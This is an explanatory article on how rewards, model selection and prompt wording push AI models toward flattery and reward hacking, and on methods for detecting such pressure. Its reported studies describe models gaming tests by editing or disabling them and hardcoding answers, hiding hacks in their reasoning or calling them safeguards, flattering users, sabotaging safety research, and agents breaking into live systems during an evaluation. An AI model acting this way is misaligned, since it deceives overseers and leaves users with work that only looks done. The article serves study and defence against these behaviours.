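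Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, described how such a measure had affected the April update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and ran an A/B test that gave different versions to different users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, but the company released it. OpenAI has also said that its A/B tests covered usage patterns as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences.

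The statement and the reporting are compatible, because a person can return every day without staying long. But choosing a model by its daily return rate can still favour flattery. In two experiments reported in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people who had interacted with a sycophantic AI were more likely to say they would use it again, and more convinced that they were right in a conflict with someone else. People don't always do what they say they will, but HH's return rate is consistent with their answers.

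The A/B test probably allowed the flattery more than it caused it. If "a handful" means five candidates, the one with the highest return rate would be about 1.16 standard deviations above average. If return rate and flattery had a correlation of 0.5, choosing that candidate would raise flattery by only 0.58 standard deviations. That seems too little to explain why so many users noticed a change overnight, unless the candidates already differed greatly in flattery. Training on the thumbs reward could have produced those differences.

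A company can also release a model that does worse on such a measure. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. By October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. So usage was a target by then, although nobody had asked for more flattery.

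### When selection is as strong as training

Choosing among finished models usually changes a behaviour less than training on the same metric does. Selection happens once, among the versions that exist, while training adjusts the model thousands of times. Under the exponential formula for a trained policy, training at strength β raises the average score by β points if the scores of the model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. At β = 4, a behaviour correlated at 0.5 with the score would rise by 2 standard deviations. A developer who only picked the highest scorer would need about 20,000 candidate models to get the same rise. Finished models from similar training runs also tend to differ less than single answers do, so a standard deviation among models is usually a smaller change.

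Singh and colleagues' results fit this. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That gain equals roughly 200 points on the leaderboard's scale, while their two versions of the larger model differed by 38 points. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the same training might gain less with human voters.

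Training can lengthen answers more than selection does, or less, depending on the kind of prompt. Singhal and colleagues trained models, and also had the original model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. On general questions, the longest of eight averaged 141 tokens, while training reached 230. If lengths followed a bell curve, they would have needed well over 100,000 answers per prompt to match training. In conversations, the longest of eight averaged 117 tokens, while training reached only 94. The original answers to these prompts varied a lot in length and selection acted directly on length, while the training reward depended only partly on it.

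The effects of selection can also add up over repeated updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Suppose that for each of five updates, a company picks the best of ten candidates on some metric, builds the next set from the winner, and gets the same spread among candidates each time. A behaviour correlated at 0.5 with the metric would rise by about 0.77 standard deviations per update, or almost 4 in total. No single update would look alarming, and comparing each version only with the one before would miss most of the change.

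Selection becomes a form of training if the developer trains the next model on the selected outputs. OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop in the goblin case. The reward favoured playful outputs, some of which contained goblins, and some of the model's outputs became examples for later fine-tuning. A model trained on those examples mentions goblins more readily, so the next batch of outputs is likely to contain more of them, even if the original reward is no longer used.

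## Testing whether an instruction not to do something reduces it

In most of those cases nobody had told the model to avoid the behaviour. A developer can forbid it in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers, without changing the reward. Suppose the prompt forbids a model from tricking the tests that grade the computer programs it writes, but a program that passes still scores 1 and one that fails still scores 0. A successful trick then earns as much as an honest solution, and more than an honest attempt that fails.

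The instruction can change how often the model tries the trick, but not the reward for using it. Suppose honest attempts always fail, and the instruction cuts the share of answers that use the trick from 20% to 1% before training starts. By the exponential formula, training at β = 4 raises that share to 36%, compared with 93% without the instruction. At β = 8 it reaches 97% even with the instruction. The instruction therefore only delays the trick, unless the model never tries it during training.

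Each of the four possible results of a ban would leave different signs here. If the instruction worked, tricks would become rare and stay rare as training went on, and the model would solve at least as many problems honestly. If the pressure continued unstated, more programs would pass the tests without more of them being correct, and the model might stop mentioning the trick in its reasoning. The sign of displacement would be a new trick the instruction hadn't listed. If there had never been pressure, the model wouldn't have tricked the tests under a neutral prompt either.

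### Five prompts with the same reward

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward depended on passing the tests, apart from a small bonus for laying out the reasoning properly. A program could pass without solving the problem by shutting the tests down before they recorded a failure, returning an object that counts as equal to any answer, or adding a settings file that turns failures into passes.

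Every prompt described these three tricks, and only the ending varied. The researchers either asked the model to hack whenever it could, told it that its only goal was to pass, told it not to hack, told it that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack, or added nothing.

All four models learned to hack under all five prompts. The share of programs that passed the tests rose, while the share that passed a stricter check not used in training stayed close to zero. The two prohibitions delayed and modestly reduced the hacking.

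The wording had a much larger effect on what some models wrote in their reasoning. An AI judge read the reasoning behind each confirmed hack and classified the hack as admitted, hidden or presented as legitimate. The table gives the share classified as admitted.

| Model | Asked to hack | Told only to pass | Nothing added | Told not to hack | Told hacking is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
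| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98% | 99% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 99% | 99% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 98% | 20% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 90% |

The smaller Qwen model is the clearest case of a prohibition causing a model to hide its hacking. The larger Qwen model already hid its hacks under the neutral prompt, so the prohibition can't have caused that. Gemma mostly kept admitting its hacks. Anyone who monitored only the smaller Qwen model's reasoning would have concluded that the prohibition had worked.

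That model often described a trick as a safeguard against cheating. It could still recognize the trick, since it picked the right answer when Hu and colleagues asked whether such code was a reward hack. But when they asked about code it might write itself, it was more likely to call the trick a safeguard, especially after training under the "misaligned" prompt.

This was about as hard a test of a prohibition as possible. The models could solve almost none of the problems honestly, so nearly all the available reward came from hacking, and the prompts that forbade the hacks also explained how to do them.

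A prohibition can reduce hacking more when honest solutions also earn reward, but it may reduce honest solutions too. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles in which a model could either find the right expression or edit the files that checked it. One Qwen model had learned to cheat from a set of examples in which only 1.2% cheated, and after reinforcement learning it hacked more than 96% of the time. Adding a prohibition to the training prompts, in either a milder or a stricter wording, kept hacking below 20%. But the model solved only about 40% of the puzzles with the milder wording. With the stricter wording it ended up solving none, and most of its attempts failed even the tests it could have edited. The police chiefs had a similar worry, that an officer might write no pointless tickets because he stops nobody.

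### A written policy and a way to report faults

Instructions may work better when nobody is training the model against them. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight current models as agents that could run code and edit files. All nine programming problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected valid answers. The prompt told the agents to keep working until their programs passed every test, which gave them a reason to cheat even without a reward.

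Gomez counted a run as hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or edited the test files, even if its program was also correct. Each model tried each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition. The table shows two Gemini models separately because they behaved so differently from the rest.

| What the agent had | All eight models | Two Gemini models | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
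| No instruction about hacking | 23.6% | 40.0% | 18.1% |
| A short instruction not to hack | 16.9% | 45.6% | 7.4% |
| A channel for reporting faults | 15.0% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| A written policy | 9.7% | 31.1% | 2.6% |
| The policy and the channel | 5.3% | 21.1% | 0% |

The short instruction defined reward hacking in general terms and told the agent not to complete the task if it could not do so without hacking. The written policy added a list of prohibited acts, such as changing tests and hardcoding outputs. It also prohibited describing an exploit as legitimate problem-solving, as the smaller Qwen model had done. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked in 49% of runs with the short instruction and 24% without it. There were only 45 runs on nine problems, so some of that increase could be due to chance.

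There was little sign that test editing replaced hardcoding under the policy. Hardcoding fell from 50 runs to 12, and test editing fell from 35 to 23. Test editing made up a larger share of the remaining hacks because it fell less.

The reporting channel let an agent send a human reviewer a description of the problem. Agents expressed doubts about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but they used their submitted answer to point out a fault in only 12%. They used the channel in 16% of runs without the policy and 26% with it. Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault. The agents weren't giving up on problems they could have solved, since they solved 51% of problems without any intervention and 53% with both the policy and the channel.

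Some of the reporting channel's effect probably came from the accompanying instructions. The prompt told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. When agents also had the policy, the prompt assured them that a report would not count as failing the task. A police department could similarly tell officers that a low monthly count won't hurt their evaluation if they explain it. Unlike a prohibition alone, this would change the consequence of a low count.

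The fall from 23.6% is also slightly exaggerated. Gomez kept only models that had hacked in at least 8% of their first runs, then used those same runs as the baseline. A model that had reached 8% by chance would tend to hack less often the next time, whatever the instruction. This doesn't affect the comparison between the short instruction and the policy, in which the policy clearly did better.

### Permission during training

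In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour instead of forbidding it, then removes the instruction after training. The developer hopes the model will learn to misbehave when told to, rather than in general. Two papers with the same main title introduced the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The trained model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish training examples, the trained model did not speak Spanish without that instruction.

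Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising to the model. When a model is trained to imitate a text, training raises its score for each word in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that word. If a Spanish word had a 2% chance without the instruction and a 95% chance with it, 1 − *p* would fall from 0.98 to 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, so its general habits change less.

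Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to behaviours that developers want to avoid, including hardcoded test answers, flattery and abusive replies. In one experiment, every training example was a reward hack, and the added instruction was to write code that would pass only the test shown. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than the original model. Presumably it had learned from the hacks how to lay out an answer without learning to cheat.

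Wording matters a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

Those two papers used imitation, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues published Anthropic's study of the same idea in reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the Anthropic models learned to hack coding tasks and then began to misbehave elsewhere, such as by sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad habit to many others emergent misalignment. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still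 hacked but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to hack without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment, where higher is worse. Inoculated models that learned to hack scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

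They also tried giving the permission earlier, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers became favourable to hacking, and it defended this view in debates. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models given no permission. A model's answers about a rule are therefore weak evidence of how the rule will affect its later training.

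### Costs of permission

An inoculation prompt, which permits hacking, can speed up hacking during training, as Jose and Stastny note. It can also displace honest work. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, inoculation nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, but correct solutions fell early in training and only partly recovered. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested also became more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to. The developer must also know in advance which behaviour to name, so the method would have been little use against the goblins.

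A more serious problem is that the behaviour may return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that taught it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then inoculated it with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Most of the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time when it was restored.

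The persona also returned, though less often, when the researchers told the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters. The prohibition shared most of its words with the permission, and the model had apparently learned to respond more to the words than to their meaning. A developer who inoculates a model against a behaviour could therefore bring that behaviour back by also forbidding it as a precaution.

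This may be less of a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues imitated that by training GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written. When given the exact training instruction, the model then gave misaligned replies 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. It gave none when the instruction had the opposite meaning. A second model, Qwen3-32B, did not benefit in the same way. Another approach is to replace the written instruction with a trained label that users can't type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that this removed the trigger for hardcoding in two of three models, though ordinary descriptions of hardcoding could still bring it back.

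### Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent can also pick up permission that nobody meant to give. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments, without any training, on about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one wrong test. Every prompt told them not to bypass the tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain if they could not finish.

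Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer that read the programs approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, with 20% of agents cheating, but 82% still cheated when the check had already accepted it.

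Vaid connects these results to research on norms, which finds that people are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. A rookie police officer who reads that quotas are illegal, then sees the officer with the most tickets get the overtime, learns that the sergeant still wants tickets. Similarly, when Vaid told lone agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

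But the rookie already knows how to write a pointless ticket, whereas the agents may have needed an example of how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. That would explain why so many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. The rookie also cares about the overtime, while the agents received no pay or promotion and their parameters did not change. They were therefore following a cue about what counted as finished work rather than responding to a consequence.

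Officers also carry a norm from one year to the next and teach it to new recruits. The agents' habit was less durable. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. However, a team of agents may be more uniform than any police department. It may consist of hundreds of copies of one model, so a cue that influences one is likely to influence most of the others.

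Some models resisted the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, often hacked when Hu and colleagues showed agents programs by a teammate that had learned to hack. It produced hacks in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, compared with less than 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

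### Rigged tests and real work

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose tasks where cheating was easy or honest work could not pass, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. Gomez also ran the models on nine problems with correct tests, and cheating fell almost to zero. A company whose tests are mostly correct should expect far less cheating than 23.6%, with or without a policy.

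Broken tasks do turn up in real work, however, where the consequences can be much worse than a hardcoded answer. Gomez describes an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 that included tasks that were impossible to complete as configured. The agents looked for ways around the faults instead of reporting them, and ended up breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The 198 tasks that no model had solved before made up 22% of the evaluation but accounted for 93% of the agents' discussions with one another.

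## Detecting pressure towards a behaviour the reward does not name

The researchers in those experiments knew which behaviour to look for because they had chosen the faulty tests themselves. A developer with an ordinary reward doesn't know which behaviours it favours. Some methods of finding out need only a reward model and a few hundred answers, so it makes sense to use them before training. Others need a trained model, and the most informative one requires repeating the same training run several times.

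### Changing one feature of an answer

In a paired-edit test, the reward model scores two versions of an answer that are meant to differ only in one behaviour. But a language model asked to add jargon to an answer may also fix its grammar, and the reward model may respond to the better grammar instead.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reduced this problem by having a model rewrite every answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it from the result. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any polish from the rewriting was in both.

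One study tested whether four reward models and three AI judges prefer answers with extra length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It used 100 questions for each feature, and three people also judged each pair of answers. The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time.

The human judgements matter because a model's preference isn't always a fault. People liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The AI judges picked the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. A developer who trained a model on those judges' scores would reward flattery that people don't particularly want.

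An edit can also remove a feature. *DynaCF* (2026) starts with two answers, one labelled as better, and strips out the better answer's formatting, padding or tone. It then measures how much the gap between the reward model's two scores changes, and whether the edited answer now scores lower than the other one. If no valid edit exists, the method records a sensitivity of zero. A developer who averages the sensitivities should leave those answers out, because they would otherwise count as tested answers that showed no sensitivity.

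### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose raters pick the confident version of an answer 55% of the time. That sounds harmless, but a reward model that learned the preference exactly would score confident answers 0.2 points higher, and training at β = 4 would raise their share from 40% to 60%. To tell a 55% preference from an even split, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 785 pairs

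The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it is real (its power). The variance of an even choice is 0.25, and 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%. Because that difference is squared, detecting a preference half as strong takes four times as many pairs.

| How often raters pick the behaviour | Pairs needed | Share after training at β = 4, starting from 40% |
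|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 44% |
| 55% | 785 | 60% |
| 60% | 196 | 77% |
| 65% | 87 | 89% |

With 100 pairs, a test can reliably detect only a preference of about 64% or more. Bharadwaj and colleagues' result for lists is far above that, but their 60.1% for length is near the limit of what 100 pairs can show. Using several models doesn't help much if they all judge the same pairs.

A reward model scores each answer, so the developer can average the differences in score instead of counting wins. If the differences follow a bell curve, averaging them over about 500 pairs detects a preference as reliably as counting wins over 785. Testing many behaviours at once requires more pairs. A developer who tests 20 behaviours at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the reward favours none of them. Dividing the 5% between the 20 tests corrects for this, but each test then needs about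 1,500 pairs, which is expensive with human raters but cheap with a reward model.

### Scoring the model's own answers

Edited answers may be unlike anything the model writes, so the developer should also sample answers from the base policy, sort them by whether they show the behaviour, and compare the two groups' average scores. The difference is the reward gap that Shapira and colleagues measured for sycophancy.

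The two tests can disagree. If answers with the behaviour earn more reward but the paired edits show no effect, the reward favours something that tends to accompany the behaviour. The reverse case, an effect in the paired edits with no reward gap, is easier to miss. Suppose a reward gives 1.2 points for accuracy and 0.5 for a confident tone, and that only a quarter of the model's confident answers are accurate, compared with two-thirds of the rest. Both groups then average 0.8 points, so the model's own answers show no gap, even though making an answer more confident without changing its accuracy would add 0.5 points.

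Training soon makes nearly every answer accurate, and among accurate answers the confident ones score half a point higher. By the exponential formula, the share of confident answers reaches 65% at β = 4. Comparing the scores of two versions of an answer that differ only in confidence would have revealed this advantage before training started.

### Searching for behaviours nobody suspected

Developers must name a behaviour before they can test for it with paired edits or reward gaps, and few would have thought to name goblins. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search the raters' choices for features that nobody specified in advance.

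The researchers first turn each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes data as a mix of a few recurring features, then sorts these differences into 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. An AI model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what they have in common. A second model checks the description against up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions don't fit. Finally, they use a regression to estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

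Applied to seven public datasets, the method revealed preferences that a developer might not want. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. A company could train a reward model on that data, write guidelines that never mention the environment, and end up with a chatbot that avoids the subject.

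In predicting the raters' choices, the features achieve only about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively right answers, such as maths and coding. They can't be sure that a feature caused the raters' choices, but a reward model can learn from a correlation either way.

Preference data can only reveal a preference about something that differs between the two answers. If no answer in the dataset mentions goblins, the search will find nothing about them, but the reward model will still score an answer that does.

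Searching the reward model itself partly avoids this problem. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, tested them with edits and identified six likely biases. These still need a larger paired-edit test, because 50 pairs are too few to measure a modest preference.

Failing to find a bias is weak evidence that none exists. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for surface features that predict the preferred answer in six parts of a benchmark, and found known biases, such as one towards length, without searching for them specifically. In one part, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. This could mean that the part had no such bias, or that it had one the method's vocabulary of features couldn't express.

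### Drawing the training setup

A developer can also look for pressure without scoring anything, by drawing which parts of the training setup affect which others. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark the system's decision and its utility, the quantity it maximizes. Their main example is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. A simplified version has three arrows:

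post → user's opinion → clicks

post → clicks

The designers want the system to show posts that suit users, without making users more extreme so that their clicks are easier to get. The reward has no term for opinions, but the top line of the diagram shows how a post could earn clicks by changing the user's opinions.

A system has what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive* when it can gain utility by using its decision to influence a variable. More exactly, the incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected utility would change if the decision stayed the same but the variable took the value that some other decision would have given it. The following example uses invented click rates.

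| Post | User's opinion stays moderate | User's opinion becomes extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% | 40% |
| Polarizing | 30% | 70% |

A calm post leaves the user moderate and gets a click 50% of the time. A polarizing post makes the user extreme and gets a click 70% of the time, so the best policy is to polarize. If the user saw the polarizing post but held the opinion that the calm post would have produced, the click rate would fall to 30%, below the calm post's 50%. The polarizing post is worth showing only because of its effect on the user, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

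The developer can check for this incentive without any numbers by looking for a path of arrows in the diagram that runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows the incentive exactly when such a path exists. They suggest removing the path by having a separate model predict clicks from the user's original opinions, and rewarding those predicted clicks instead of the actual ones. In the example, the calm post would then score 50 and the polarizing post 30. The fix fails if the developer trains the prediction model on users whom earlier posts have polarized.

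A related criterion, the *response incentive*, is useful for analysing sycophancy. There is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy changes its decision when that variable changes. Suppose a user mentions a false belief and then rates the answer. If the belief affects the rating, the diagram allows a response incentive, because the model can score higher by adapting its answer to the belief. The incentive disappears if a grader instead compares the answer with a reference solution and the belief gives no information about that solution. Two other criteria cover what a system would gain from knowing a variable (value of information) or from setting it directly (value of control).

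A path shows that an incentive is possible but does not show that it is strong. The diagram is also only as accurate as its arrows, and whoever draws it has to know that posts affect opinions to include that arrow. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation by Evans and colleagues in which this incentive had the predicted effect. The algorithm learned to polarize users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably.

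Training can also change a behaviour when there is no path from it to the reward. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects, which are changes that an optimal policy causes but gains nothing from. This test would not flag the student models that learned to prefer wolves from lists of numbers, because mentioning wolves was not rewarded.

### Repeating the training with one part changed

Once training starts, the developer can track the behaviour as optimization gets stronger. Best-of-N selection previews this with little compute, but it shows the direction of the pressure better than its size because it depends only on how the reward ranks the answers. Suppose 40% of answers sound confident, and these all score higher than the rest by the same amount. The best of four will sound confident 87% of the time, whether that gap is 0.01 points or 5. With a gap of 0.01, training with the usual penalty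 at β = 4 would raise the share only from 40% to 41%.

A rising curve also doesn't show which part of the reward caused the rise. To find out, the developer can retrain from the same base policy without the suspected part, such as the thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update.

Deleting part of a reward also changes how much weight the rest gets. The developer can avoid most of this problem by calculating the thumbs scores as usual, then shuffling them at random among answers to the same prompt. The scores are as large and as varied as before, but on average they are no longer related to what an answer contains. If flattery still rises, something other than the thumbs scores is causing it.

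A single rerun isn't enough, because two runs with the same reward can turn out differently by chance. If the thumbs reward had no effect, the chance that all four runs with it would show more flattery than all four without it is 1 in 70. With three of each, the chance is 1 in 20. Jose and Stastny used four or five runs for each condition in their study of inoculation. They also trained control models in the same coding environment with the loopholes closed, which removed the reward for hacking but kept the coding problems.

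*Reward Bias Substitution* reports twelve runs that show why the developer should track more than one behaviour. The runs trained the same small Llama model with the same reward model and differed only in the length penalty, which was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each level. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who tracked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success.

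Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The paper interprets this as pressure moving from length to confidence. But caveats add length, so the penalty may instead have created a new pressure to drop them. Training on the penalty alone, without the reward model, would help distinguish these explanations.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no benchmark score on a fixed set of answers can be used before training to distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the answers worse. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the benchmark, the reward and the correction the same and changes only the base policy. The correction succeeds with one base policy and backfires with another, because the outcome depends on what each policy tends to write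 instead.

The paper also reran a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter ones, and three of those four were more biased by length than before the correction. The within-prompt result is the one that matters, because training compares answers to the same prompt.

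The practical advice is to try a corrected reward on at least two base policies and to track length, confidence and sycophancy each time. The paper surveyed 30 published corrections, and none had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it to another behaviour.

### Unit tests for hidden incentives

Changing the training algorithm can produce a new behaviour even when the reward stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built two tiny environments to detect this. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour with enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

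In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the honest guess is zero for each. But guessing above 0.5 for the first number makes the second perfectly predictable in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest guesses give an average squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always guesses just above 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but eliminates its error on the second, so it lowers its total error to about 1.25 by changing what it has to predict.

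In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximise only the present reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to follow an incentive the designers meant to hide.

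Ordinary training passed both tests. Population-based training often failed them when the population was large. This method trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated earlier were benefiting from it when the method compared them, so the method kept and copied them.

Without such selection, a simpler algorithm, Q-learning, also failed in three of five experiments. Its moves tended to repeat, so cooperation usually followed cooperation and looked more rewarding than it was.

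Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This largely worked in the unit tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests change faster and further. Only recommenders with accuracy above 60% showed the extra change, so a weak model may pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

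These tests used learners with very few parameters, and later work has applied the idea to language models. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant shortcuts in text-based games so that a program can record every time a model takes one. Nobody has to read the transcripts to decide what counts as cheating, but the program detects only the planted shortcuts.

### Inferring the reward from the trained model

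An outside auditor may have the trained model and its base policy but not the reward. The exponential formula can then run backwards:

r(y) = (1/β) × log(new probability of y / old probability of y) + a constant

For the policy whose confident answers went from 40% to 83%, the odds of a confident answer rose by a factor of 7.39, whose natural logarithm is 2. An auditor who knows that β was 4 can infer that the reward gap was 0.5 points. Without β, the auditor can't tell a gap of 0.5 at β = 4 from a gap of 2 at β = 1.

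*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reward without calculating these probabilities directly. The researchers train a new model to pick out the trained policy's answer from a group in which all the others came from the base policy, and use the scores that do this best as the estimate. In tests where they knew the true reward, the estimates correlated with it at 0.89 or higher. They then broke the estimated reward down into features and identified those responsible for reward hacking with a precision above 90%. This identification required some known examples of the hacking, which a developer wouldn't have for a behaviour they didn't suspect.

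Different rewards can also produce the same policy, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that two rewards may lead to identical outputs in training but very different behaviour in new situations. To account for this ambiguity, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a range of possible rewards and narrows it as evidence comes in. It also flags prompts on which the estimate isn't reliable.

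The inference assumes that the reward caused every change in the policy, but some training algorithms make a model's existing behaviours more common even when the reward is random. An auditor would wrongly attribute that change to the reward.

Behaviour alone may give only a moderate signal, even when the auditor knows what to look for. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) tried to detect whether a developer had broken a rule against using private documents in reinforcement learning. For each of two datasets, the researchers trained 50 policies with the prohibited use and 50 without it. With the false-alarm rate limited to 10%, they detected the prohibited use in 67% of cases for one dataset and 60% for the other, with wide margins of error. If one developer in ten broke the rule, fewer than half of the models flagged would come from those developers, even at the 67% detection rate.

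### Blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators try to find out what is wrong with a model without being told what to look for. Researchers measure how well this works by first training a known behaviour into the model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams worked out the model's objective. The team that failed had no access to the model's parameters or training data.

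Measuring how often audits succeed takes more than one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56, each made by training one of 14 behaviours into a Llama model in one of four ways. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Further training taught the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

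| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Ordinary chat and vectors that steer the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Ordinary chat and many automatically written openings for the model to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
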